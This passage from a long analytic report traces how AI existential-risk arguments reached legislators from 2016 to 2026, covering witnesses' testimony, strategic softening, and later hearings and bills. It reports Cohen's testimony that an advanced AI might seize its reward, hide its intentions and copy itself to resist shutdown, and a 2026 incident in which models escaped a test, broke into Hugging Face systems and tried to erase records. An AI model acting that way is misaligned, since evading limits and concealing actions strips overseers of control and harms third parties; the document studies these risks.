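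It is unclear who persuaded the senators. The definition of existential risk comes from a small academic field in which FHI and CSER were prominent, so someone involved in the drafting had probably read the field's work or taken advice from people who had. Yet no witness at the congressional hearings on AI between 2016 and 2019 is known to have asked for an assessment of this kind, and after Covid senators had an obvious reason to plan for catastrophes without academic advice. Private advice is a plausible explanation, but the shared definition is weak evidence for it.

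The department later gave the work to a research centre run by the RAND Corporation, which Jason Matheny had led as president since July 2022. RAND's researchers wrote a separate chapter on AI.

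## How the arguments were changed for official audiences

Nick Bostrom, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk all warned officials about very capable AI, but none of them presented all six parts of the argument behind the warning. Comparing what they told officials with what they or their organisations had published shows which parts they left out and which they reworded.

### What the witnesses kept

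Bostrom's book contains all six parts. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016, revised 2018) also discusses an intelligence explosion, human extinction and research on control. Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn worked on AI governance at FHI. Cotton-Barratt wrote a note with Toby Ord in 2014 on how quickly AI might pass the human level, and a paper in 2015 on how to spread work on existential risk over time, with AI as its main example.

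The nearest texts for Brockman are OpenAI's founding announcement of December 2015 and its 2018 charter. For CSER, they are Beard's summary of the centre's 2017 evidence to the Lords and a 2012 article by its co-founders Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, *Artificial intelligence – can we keep it in the box?* Musk wrote no papers on the subject, so the table covers only what he told the governors.

"Stated" means a listener could have repeated the claim afterwards. "Softened" means the speaker gave a weaker or partial version, and "absent" means the speaker did not make the claim. Each cell lists the published work first and the evidence to officials second.

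| Part of the argument | Bostrom: book / Lords 2017 | Cotton-Barratt: papers / Commons 2016 | Brockman: OpenAI texts / Senate statement 2016 / House 2018 | CSER: article / summary of 2017 evidence | Musk: governors 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level AI is possible | stated / softened | stated / stated | stated / softened / stated | stated / softened | stated |
| 2. Its abilities may then rise fast | stated / absent | stated / absent | absent / absent / softened | stated / absent | softened |
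| 3. Intelligence does not settle goals | stated / absent | absent / softened | absent / absent / softened | stated / absent | stated |
| 4. Most goals favour gaining resources and resisting shutdown | stated / absent | absent / absent | absent / absent / absent | softened / absent | absent |
| 5. The result could be extinction | stated / absent | stated / softened | softened / absent / softened | stated / softened | stated |
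| 6. Researchers should solve control first | stated / softened | stated / stated | stated / softened / stated | stated / softened | softened |

Bostrom's last cell, for example, is marked "softened". In the book he argues that researchers should solve the control problem before anybody builds a superintelligence. In the House of Lords transcript he recommends a "parallel track" beside the technical work to ensure that Britain develops AI "responsibly, safely and ethically". He keeps the idea that safety needs its own effort, but doesn't say that the control problem is unsolved, that it has to be solved first or that there may be no second chance. A stricter reader could mark the cell "absent", since hardly any minister would disagree with his recommendation. Only one part of the book's argument would then remain in his evidence.

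Musk told the governors that companies should have to wait until regulators were satisfied, a tougher demand than anyone else in the table made, but he didn't mention the research that would satisfy them.

Officials mostly heard the first and last parts of the argument, that human-level AI was possible and that its safety deserved work. They heard little about why a capable machine would be dangerous. Nobody listed in the table gave them the fourth part, which explains why people might be unable to correct a mistake. Length does not explain the omission, because MIRI had fitted both the third and fourth parts into a reply of no more than 2,000 words to the White House.

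In three cells of the table, the witnesses said more to officials than appeared in the published work. Cotton-Barratt's papers were for readers who already took the danger seriously, and he discussed goals in the Commons because a member asked him about "value alignment". Brockman's 2018 testimony went further on speed and goals than OpenAI's texts did. Those texts are a lenient comparison, however, because OpenAI had already written them for the public. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Neither the founding announcement nor Brockman's testimony contains as strong a claim.

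### What they said instead

Cotton-Barratt gave the Commons survey odds on when human-level AI might arrive, rather than explaining why it could be dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues argue in their paper that a decision-maker who can't follow a technical argument has to rely on "cryptic and sometimes conflicting edicts" from experts, and is worse placed than one who understands how the technology works. By that standard, two minutes on the machine that calculates pi would have helped the members more than a range of dates. Yet Bostrom and colleagues also rely on surveys in the same paper, citing them in a footnote to show that many researchers take superintelligence seriously and declining to argue the point themselves.

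Bostrom also replaced distant possibilities with familiar ones. The peers were worried about lorry drivers, and when Lord Levene asked about jobs, Bostrom mentioned offshoring and Amazon's effect on shops. He left out the paper's argument about much larger changes. In it, he and his colleagues imagine cheap machines that could do almost all human work, including scientific research. They calculate what it would take to pay everyone alive $40,000 a year from 5 per cent of the world's output. Paying 7.6 billion people would take about $304 trillion a year, so the world economy would have to produce about $6 quadrillion a year, or 50 to 75 times its 2017 level. That is only about six doublings, and they expect advanced AI to make doublings much more frequent.

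Words such as "safety", "verification" and "transparency" replaced "control". Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the Commons committee, asked whether people might come to trust "an active verification process" that checked whether a learning system had learned to do something different. Cotton-Barratt called this another form of transparency. Verification and transparency are useful for finding out what a system is doing, but the control problem also includes cases where people can tell what it is doing and the system prevents them from changing it.

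In his Senate statement, Brockman put "safety, security, and ethics" under one heading and used the hacking of the retailer Target as his example. A senator could have agreed with him while thinking only of credit card theft. In slides that FLI published, Dafoe (2019) similarly listed alignment among the political challenges of "(Near-Term) AI", eighth of nine items on algorithms, after privacy, fairness and security. The list is accurate, since existing systems can also pursue the wrong goals, but readers could not tell from it that some researchers thought alignment could decide whether humanity survives.

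The difference was greatest in what the witnesses asked governments to do. Bostrom and colleagues want the world to be able to take drastic measures if countries' failure to agree would otherwise lead to catastrophe. They call this "conditional stabilization", and their examples are intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous scientific knowledge, and a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. Bostrom (2017) listed the same aim in slides from January of that year, nine months before he gave evidence to the Lords. He wrote "doom" beside three suppositions: that a finished AI needs significant extra work to make it safe, that operating it safely makes it perform worse at first, and that the world after advanced AI contains inventions that make civilisation easy to destroy. He recommended openness for the time being, but wanted leading groups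 to be able to withhold their science and algorithms later.

In October he asked the peers to make government data more accessible and to study Canada's strategy. That advice looks less inconsistent in light of the paper, which also treats fast progress as desirable, partly so that people alive now can benefit. But no committee heard that the director of an Oxford institute thought the world might one day need global surveillance, though legislators would probably have had strong views on it.

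Brockman asked the House for measurement, which he described as a "low touch" way to begin a dialogue. His stated reason for asking for so little was that he did not think people had "much ability to change the timeline", since so many organisations were involved. Someone who believed this would recommend forecasts over restrictions even if he was very worried, but the belief is also convenient for a laboratory that wants to build AGI.

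Comparisons with regulated industries made the subject sound manageable. Philip Nelson, who was sceptical about the dangers, told the Commons that people fly without fear because an authority regulates aviation and every accident leads to a proper investigation. When Blackwood asked whether driverless cars should have a similar system, Nelson thought it sensible. The comparison works well for cars but badly for extinction, because air safety improved as people studied crashes, and nobody would be left to study an extinction. Musk used cars, aircraft and medicines to make this point, so the comparison could also alarm an audience.

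Bostrom told the peers that AI should benefit all of humanity, but left out the reason he and his colleagues give in the paper. They argue that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of extinction from superintelligence, so in fairness she should also share the gains. Without the shared risk, the principle sounds like ordinary generosity, and the Lords committee could put it first in its code while dismissing superintelligence.

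### The questions and the panels

The questions witnesses were asked explain some of these changes. The peers asked Bostrom about "the coming decade", and the chairman noted that the witnesses had probably seen the questions beforehand. When Lord Giddens asked about the book itself in 2014, Bostrom spoke of "enormous dangers". Brockman's two appearances differ in a similar way. The House Science Committee's *Hearing Charter* (2018) included general AI in the purpose of the 2018 hearing, and he spoke about AGI there at length. The 2016 Senate hearing had no such purpose, and his statement for it doesn't mention AGI. OpenAI had also published its own charter by the 2018 hearing, so the hearing's purpose was not the only thing that had changed.

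Levene's question about jobs set no time limit. He asked whether the government should start planning now or whether it was still too early, and Bostrom introduced the ten-year limit himself. The chairman also invited witnesses to expand on their points in further written evidence. Cotton-Barratt had even more freedom, because members asked him directly about general-purpose machines, verification and alignment. Musk is the clearest example of a witness going beyond the question, because the governor asked him about jobs and he talked about the end of civilisation.

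Sceptics on the panel might also have made some witnesses cautious, but they did not always have this effect. Michael Wooldridge sat beside Bostrom in the Lords and said that general AI was not in sight. At the parliamentary meeting of July 2018, Bostrom shared the platform with Edward Felten and Joanna Bryson, who both argued against an intelligence explosion. He still said that failure to control such systems was virtually certain to end in harm. Brockman also contradicted the government's witness on the dates for AGI. Cotton-Barratt is the witness most likely to have been influenced, since he twice said he agreed with a panel whose members had called general AI extremely remote.

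The number of witnesses probably affected the testimony more than their opinions did. Musk appeared alone, while three witnesses shared the Lords session, which had to end at 4.45 "sharp". The chairman fitted the last two questions into about two minutes.

### Uncertainty and strategy

All these people were uncertain, and said so in their published work too. Bostrom and colleagues write only that it is plausible that the risk of destruction, including extinction, "would not be... very small". *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, an earlier version of the paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, had said that superintelligence "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century". By 2018 they called it a "speculative prospect" and said they would not argue that it was plausible. They may have changed their minds, or the anonymous reviewers they thank may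 have prompted the change. Either way, Bostrom was becoming more guarded with academic readers too.

Uncertainty is a good reason to soften a claim, but it doesn't explain leaving one out. Somebody who is unsure whether AI could cause extinction can say so, as the paper does in one sentence. Uncertainty also doesn't explain why witnesses so often left out the third and fourth parts of the argument, which are mainly reasoning about goals and don't depend on a date. If witnesses had dropped the parts they were least sure of, they would have kept the modest third part and dropped the survey dates.

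The remaining explanation is deliberate strategy, for which the evidence is suggestive but indirect. The 2018 paper is designed to persuade people who disagree. It looks for a function that converts the weight someone gives to economic equality today into the weight the same person should give it in the special circumstances of advanced AI. In the simplest case, the function adds a fixed amount, so a socialist and a libertarian would both move in the same direction from very different starting points. This approach is meant to be useful to "a wide range of actors". The paper treats superintelligence as an assumption and invites anyone who rejects it to read on as an intellectual exercise. This is tactful but also open, because readers know what they have to assume, which a peer who heard about the common good in 2017 did not.

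Dafoe's slides define policy as the "translation of long-term goals into concrete near-term policy actions" and list "fearful backlash; clumsy policy" among the political challenges. An adviser who thinks this way has reason to ask for modest measures and avoid frightening people. The researcher Seth Baum was more explicit in his 2018 paper *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*. He wrote that emphasising near-term AI would often be advantageous in practice, because AI researchers and policymakers were more interested in it.

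Baum was not one of these witnesses, and Dafoe was describing policy work in general, so neither can show what Cotton-Barratt or Bostrom intended in their testimony. Among the witnesses, it was the sceptic Wooldridge who later said he had set out to dispel what he saw as crazy ideas.

People at FHI clearly spoke differently depending on their audience. In 2017 Dafoe addressed a conference of effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which concern about existential risk is common. According to the published summary, he said that superhuman AI in strategically important fields was likely within several decades, that some experts expected it within two decades, and that it could pose existential risks. Bostrom told the Lords none of this that year. This compares two different people, but they worked at the same institute and were writing a paper together.

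The questions Bostrom was asked and the short time he had probably explain most of the difference, though not his answer on jobs. Cotton-Barratt had better opportunities to make his arguments and used them cautiously. His caution is consistent with a strategy of asking for what officials might accept, but also with a mathematician's dislike of making claims he couldn't prove.

### The near-term and long-term camps

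Baum described two factions, "presentists", who want people to focus on existing AI, and "futurists", who want them to focus on much more capable systems. He thought their dispute mattered less than whether people developed AI for society's benefit or out of intellectual curiosity. He argued that both factions could support research and policies that make any kind of AI more beneficial, and that each gained when the other drew attention to AI's effects on society.

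Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped lead the two Cambridge centres that sent evidence to the Lords, called the division between near-term and long-term concerns a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They wanted researchers to pay more attention to the connections between the two. Cave took the same approach in his 2021 evidence to the Lords on risk planning.

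Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" blur four separate choices. A researcher may focus on existing systems or far more capable ones, on immediate effects or distant ones, on well-understood harms or speculative ones, and on harms of every size or only the largest. People who agree on one of these may disagree on the others. Wooldridge's "flying landmines" used existing technology and could have appeared immediately, but they could also have killed people on a huge scale. In the surveys Bostrom used, human-level AI had a one in ten chance of arriving within five years of the Lords session, which is too soon to count as long-term.

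Labels such as "long-term" did some damage in hearings. Legislators took the term to mean that a subject could wait, when a witness might have meant that it was uncertain or very large. Cotton-Barratt used the word repeatedly, and Blackwood concluded that the technology was at an early stage. A witness who separated the four choices could have said that the date was unknown, the harm might be extreme and the research would take years, which is a better reason to start early.

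Not everyone thought the camps could simply combine. Money and researchers' time are limited, and someone who considers extinction a serious possibility will not divide them equally. Baum's and Cave's proposals work best for measures that both camps already want, such as testing and transparency. They help less when one camp wants to slow the most capable systems and the other wants to regulate hiring software. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, argues that the field needs a broad scope and close collaboration within it. That would keep both camps talking to each other, but someone would still have to set priorities.

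### Did the witnesses hide what they believed?

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who worked at the AI company Conjecture and were themselves afraid of AI, made the charge of concealment in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They criticised people who privately wanted work on AGI to stop but asked politicians only for what seemed feasible, for fear of sounding extreme. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, even if every sentence is true. They were describing people they had met during that year's debate on pausing AI, but the description also partly fits the evidence witnesses gave in 2016 and 2017.

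In 2025, Nate Soares made a gentler version of the case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He urged people, including those in policy, to say plainly what they believe, and thought that listeners take a warning less seriously when the speaker seems embarrassed by it. Soares had written MIRI's 2016 reply to the White House, which explained the mechanism well but never mentioned extinction.

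A strong defence of the witnesses is that they had published their views. Bostrom's book sold widely, Giddens had asked him about it, and Viscount Ridley had debated with him in Mexico. Price's submission to the Commons quoted Turing on machines taking control, and members could read it on the committee's website. This openness makes it less likely that the witnesses meant to deceive anyone. But most members won't have read the book or all the submissions, and committees call witnesses partly to spare members that reading.

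A second defence is that frightened governments may act badly. Bostrom and colleagues warn that countries could lose out through hasty, ill-conceived regulation, and in their view a race to build AI before a rival does would be worse still. This is a serious reason for restraint. But restraint also means that a witness decides for the legislature how much danger it can be trusted to hear about, and members who don't know this is happening cannot object.

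It is hard to say whether candour would have achieved more. Musk, the bluntest speaker, did not get a regulator, but he also gave the governors little evidence and nothing they could enact. The French parliamentary office responded to public warnings about AI by calling for vigilance against alarmism. Cautious witnesses obtained some research recommendations and a voluntary code. No witness calmly set out all six parts with the objections to them, so it is unclear what that might have persuaded a committee to do.

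Of the individual witnesses, Brockman is the least open to the criticism that he toned down his argument, because he spoke openly to the House about AGI and its dangers, though he did not say what the worst outcome was. The criticism applies more to Cotton-Barratt, who was invited several times to say why his institute was worried and replied that AI might turn out to be the best thing, the worst thing or "somewhere in the middle". That was true and may have been exactly what he thought, but it gave the members no reason to ask about extinction.

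### Did the subject crowd out present harms?

Other critics had the opposite complaint, that people were talking about superintelligence too much. Kate Crawford, who studied AI's social effects at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* in June 2016 that worry about an existential threat distracted from discrimination by systems already in use. She argued that the people most worried about superintelligence were mostly affluent white men, for whom it might well be the biggest threat left, while others already faced biased policing and hiring. Ryan Calo made the same objection to Musk's warnings.

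The hearings give Crawford's complaint little support. Members usually asked one or two questions about machines escaping control, often with an apology or a reference to *Terminator*, and then returned to jobs, data, skills and foreign competition. If anything, the witnesses from existential-risk organisations spent their time on the critics' subjects, such as privacy and the transparency of medical software. The complaint applies better to newspapers, which gave Musk's remarks far more space than any committee did, and perhaps to donors.

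In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments on how such narratives affect the public. The 10,800 participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern throughout. This is good evidence that the two worries don't compete in a person's mind within a single experiment. A committee with three months and a fixed number of witnesses faces a different situation, because inviting one person leaves fewer places for others.

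Influence of that kind need not appear in transcripts. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another, and that members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations carry the community's ideas with them. If they are right, counting minutes at hearings misses much of what Crawford was worried about. The softening of arguments for officials would also matter less, since an official who used to work in the field doesn't need a witness to explain it. Their study describes how such influence could work but doesn't show that it changed a particular law.

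The organisations' own accounts of their influence need some caution. Universities have a financial reason to make their policy influence look large, because REF 2021, the national assessment of British university research, helps to determine public funding. One REF case study of policy influence cites *Superintelligence* and the paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn among its underlying research, and also describes work on the malicious use of AI in the digital, physical and political domains. The Lords committee did use the work on malicious use, but in the same report it set aside the main claim of *Superintelligence*.

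## What happened to the witnesses' claims and advice after 2022

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began a new inquiry into how to govern AI on 20 October 2022, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT six weeks later. When public hearings began on 25 January 2023, the chair, Greg Clark, read out three questions that ChatGPT had written for him within two seconds. Later that morning, a witness told the members that AI "could kill everyone", a claim that Owen Cotton-Barratt had not made to the committee in 2016.

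### The Commons session of January 2023

Michael Cohen, a doctoral student in engineering science at Oxford, testified before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. Michael Osborne, who had spoken to the committee about jobs in 2016, joined by video. According to the transcript, Graham Stringer, who had asked the "Terminator" question in 2016, asked Osborne "whether we should be frightened of it or not". Osborne predicted only that change would be rapid.

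Answering a question about bias, Osborne said that AI meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want". He gave the example of a dog in Paris in 1908 that people rewarded with a piece of steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. He said the dog then started pushing children in and was soon rescuing them every other day.

Cohen compared training AI, in which developers reward the behaviour they like, to training an animal with treats. A dog will obey unless it finds the treat cupboard, but a bear is stronger than its trainer and would take the bag of treats. Similarly, an AI system that was much more intelligent than people and planned ahead could get more reward by seizing control of the reward itself. It would then put all the energy it could into guarding its position, leaving none for people.

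Together, Cohen and Osborne covered every part of Bostrom's argument except the intelligence explosion, though they asked mainly for regulation, whereas Bostrom had asked for research. They covered this much partly because Cohen's written evidence used the words "existential risk" and a member, Aaron Bell, asked him about it.

Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative who had started the all-party group on AI, asked whether people could just pull the plug. Cohen said they could today, but that a much more intelligent system would avoid alarming anyone while they still could, and might copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and asked about checking that systems give repeatable results. Bell compared Cohen's fear with the old worry that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen replied that the CERN worry had disappeared when academics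 looked closely, whereas this one had not. It had persisted among some academics who looked closely, but others, such as Michael Wooldridge, were not persuaded. Osborne said the bleak scenario was realistic, and compared the threat to people with the threat people had posed to the dodo.

Cohen's advice on law was more precise than Cotton-Barratt's. He said "AI is the wrong concept" to regulate, because a system that only makes predictions, even one that imitates people, would not behave like the bear. He wanted rules only against agents that plan over long periods using a learned model of the world. That distinction has since become harder to draw, because developers have trained language models, which began as imitators, to carry out long tasks on their own.

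Computer Weekly led its report of the session with Osborne's complaint that technology companies were dropping safeguards to keep up with one another.

### The Senate hearing of July 2023

In Washington six months later, a senator raised the subject himself. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened a Senate hearing on 25 July by mentioning human extinction and a machine that resists "any turning off". The US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) records three witnesses: Stuart Russell; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal; and Dario Amodei, who had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and now ran the AI company Anthropic.

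Russell repeated Alan Turing's warning about machines taking control, which Huw Price had sent to the Commons in 2016. Russell compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had emailed to announce their arrival. He asked for a kill switch that people would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. Bengio wanted the world to spend at least as much on protection from AI as on making it more capable, whereas FLI had asked for 5 per cent in 2016.

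Amodei covered the threat to humanity from autonomous systems in his written statement, but spoke instead about biological weapons, a risk he thought combined "imminence and severity". Earlier witnesses had also left loss of control out of their spoken evidence, but Amodei told the senators he was choosing which risk to discuss. Blumenthal's first question was about elections, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, began by asking how much of Anthropic Google owned.

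Even so, *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* records far more relevant quotations than the handful expected. The change was not universal. In November, the economist Daron Acemoglu told another Senate committee that the emphasis on general intelligence was "not just a chimera" but also a distraction from tools that help workers (Adkins, 2023, *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*).

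### The forecasts

Cotton-Barratt had cited perhaps a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI in the 2020s. Three years of the decade remain, so nobody can score that forecast yet. If human-level AI arrives by the end of 2029, it will count heavily against any sceptic who had said 1 per cent in 2016, since Cotton-Barratt's figure made that outcome ten times as likely. Its failure to arrive would hardly count against Cotton-Barratt, because the sceptic would have given that outcome 99 per cent and Cotton-Barratt 90, a ratio of only 1.1.

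Some forecasters now give much higher odds. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to make forecasts for OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that he saw about a 50 per cent chance of AI systems doing the whole AI research process themselves by the end of 2028. He added that AI already wrote almost all the code at the leading companies (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Automating AI research does not require AI to match humans in every job, but I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on it.

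The more sceptical evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of experts and of people with good forecasting records. In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and put the date at 2050 if it does. Together, these answers imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The surveys that Cotton-Barratt cited gave even odds by 2040 to 2050, but for an easier test. They asked about doing most jobs as well as a typical person, whereas the institute's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This difference may explain why the experts seem no bolder after ten years of rapid progress. The institute has also warned that benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating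 progress.

Nick Jennings's prediction that nobody in the room would be troubled by out-of-control AI in their lifetime also covers decades still to come. His reason, that nobody knew how to make the leap from existing methods, has held up poorly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. That length rose from about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026. These are mostly software tasks, so the measure does not prove general ability.

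The event closest to what Stringer asked about came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed-off test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, as Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) recounts. The researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's parent foundation that September, said the models did this because they thought Hugging Face might have information about the test. That closely resembles Cohen's dog looking for the treat cupboard. The models also tried to erase the record of their actions. The episode does not refute Jennings, since OpenAI contained the models and nothing like Skynet occurred, but it does show a system evading its makers' limits in pursuit of a goal only ten years after he called the subject remote.

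Wooldridge's claim of "essentially no progress" in general AI is harder to judge, because he meant conscious machines and there is no accepted test for machine consciousness. The Lords committee's broader version, which also covered machines that only simulate human abilities, now looks wrong. A single language model can write essays, programs and legal summaries, and no program could do all three in 2017.

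Witnesses also overestimated progress. Wooldridge called driverless car technology "solved" and thought it plausible that the cars would be on motorways by 2022, but they were not on British motorways by then. Elon Musk told the governors that almost all new cars would be autonomous within ten years, a forecast that runs to July 2027 and will almost certainly fail. Osborne told the Commons in 2023 that experts had underestimated progress in some areas, such as language models, and overestimated it in others, such as driverless cars.

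### Measurement and law

Greg Brockman and Jack Clark had asked the US government to measure AI progress. It now does so to a fair degree through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency Clark had suggested. Private organisations publish more measurements, including comparisons that were not available to senators in 2016. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* compared new models from OpenAI and Anthropic on two public indexes and reported a tie on one and a three-point gap on the other.

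However, new AI systems keep becoming too capable for the existing tests to measure. METR said in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, so the measure became least precise for the systems that mattered most. Legislators also need to know what AI might do unasked, and Brockman's request, though good advice, has produced far weaker evidence about that than about what AI can do. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that, at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst-case risk.

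Wooldridge opposed a general AI law, MIRI warned the White House against broad regulation, and Brockman thought existing agencies were enough. Britain has followed this advice and still has no general AI law. The European Union did not, and its experience partly supports the witnesses. The Commission's 2021 proposal organised the rules by intended purpose and so largely missed general-purpose models, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. A detailed law written in 2016 would probably have missed more. But the 2021 proposal is also a good example of why Cotton-Barratt had told the Commons to check that new rules would still work if AI became radically more capable.

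American lawmakers have moved furthest from the old advice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on the most advanced systems as of December 2026, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a licence before release. This is close to what Musk asked for in 2017, when Governor Ducey could not see what Musk wanted beyond "slow down". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with a bill that would ban superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison (Global News, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, 2026).

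None of these is law. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. The Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast that favours strong legislation. It is therefore still unclear whether waiting was right, since that depends on whether Congress acts before it needs to.

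### What the witnesses say now

Wooldridge still sees no clear path to general AI and thinks companies use the idea to attract investors, according to Realtid's *Oxfordprofessorn*, a Swedish summary of his *Guardian* interview. He gave a Royal Society lecture titled "This is not the AI we were promised" in February 2026, before that year's strongest models appeared. The synopsis in Stagetext's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) calls current systems remarkable but says they fail basic tests of rational intelligence because they can't tell what is true and are "hopelessly inconsistent". He also thinks talk of existential risk has crowded out more pressing questions, according to Johnathan Bi's *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next*.

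Wooldridge's worries have nevertheless grown. In 2017 he was concerned about unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons. The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026) reports that he now describes AI companies as trapped in a race, and thinks it "very plausible" that the rush will end in a disaster like the burning of the airship *Hindenburg*. FLI and MIRI had described much the same race to the White House ten years earlier. Wooldridge now accepts their account of the incentives but disagrees with them about where the technology is heading.

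Bostrom's institute, FHI, closed on 16 April 2024, as governments were becoming interested in its subject. FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The closure resulted from a dispute within the university and is not evidence for or against FHI's forecasts.

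Bostrom told the Lords' Digital Skills Committee in 2014 that faster progress might be good for people alive today but bad for humanity in the long run. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) develops the first half of that claim. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will die without some great advance in medicine. He argues that even a high risk of catastrophe may be worth accepting for them, and that the best course is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full use. He deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation, so the paper does not retract *Superintelligence*, though a minister who read only the paper would get nearly the opposite impression.

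Musk presents his record as consistent. When he backed a Californian AI safety bill in August 2024, he wrote that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. In March 2023 he had signed an FLI letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful systems for six months, and later that year he launched his own AI company, xAI. Introducing one of its models in July 2025, he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would not be good for humanity, and that he would at least like to be alive to see it. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Musk's conduct since 2017 has been in line with what he told the governors that year, that no company could realistically hold back alone.

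### Who testifies in 2026

In October 2015, Bostrom and Max Tegmark spoke at a side event on chemical and nuclear materials. On 23 September 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, briefed the UN Security Council itself at a meeting chaired by the French foreign minister. Amodei warned that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Bengio, who now co-chairs a scientific panel created by the General Assembly, called the dangers "real and imminent".

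Amodei also made requests that diplomats could act on. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) lists three: narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology; and common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Bostrom had not given delegates anything this concrete. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, objected to "fear-based narratives" although his own company had been the victim in July. He thought the greater danger was that a few companies and countries would hold all the power.

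The Council did not agree on a response. Britain and France wanted international action and China wanted stronger regulation, but the American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

A week earlier, on 16 September, Geoffrey Hinton had briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023. Sanders convened the meeting, and *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists Tegmark among the invited speakers. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). Only one Republican senator came, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026). Hinton was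 not under oath, and there is no transcript of the meeting.

His deadline should be treated with some caution, because, as Osborne reminded the Commons in 2023, Hinton had predicted in 2016 that radiologists would be out of work within six years, and they were not. Hinton's access to political leaders has nevertheless grown. In November he was on the programme for the first EU summit on AI, in Dublin, as one of two outside guests invited to open the discussion for the 27 national leaders. Ten years earlier, members of the European Parliament had cut a sentence about human survival from a non-binding resolution.

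The speakers have changed along with the settings. In 2016 the warnings came from philosophers and mathematicians at small institutes, and now they come mostly from people who built the technology or still sell it. The new speakers know more about the systems, and officials can hardly call them outsiders, but they also have more to gain from the rules, a conflict of interest that Cotton-Barratt did not have.

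### Did the earlier testimony make a difference?

Blumenthal gave the earlier witnesses their strongest endorsement in 2023, when he introduced Russell as someone whose publications and testimony had shaped efforts such as the EU AI Act. But chairmen usually praise the witnesses they introduce, and Blumenthal did not name a clause that Russell had influenced. Minutes later, Russell himself said that people had "pretty much completely ignored" Turing's warning.

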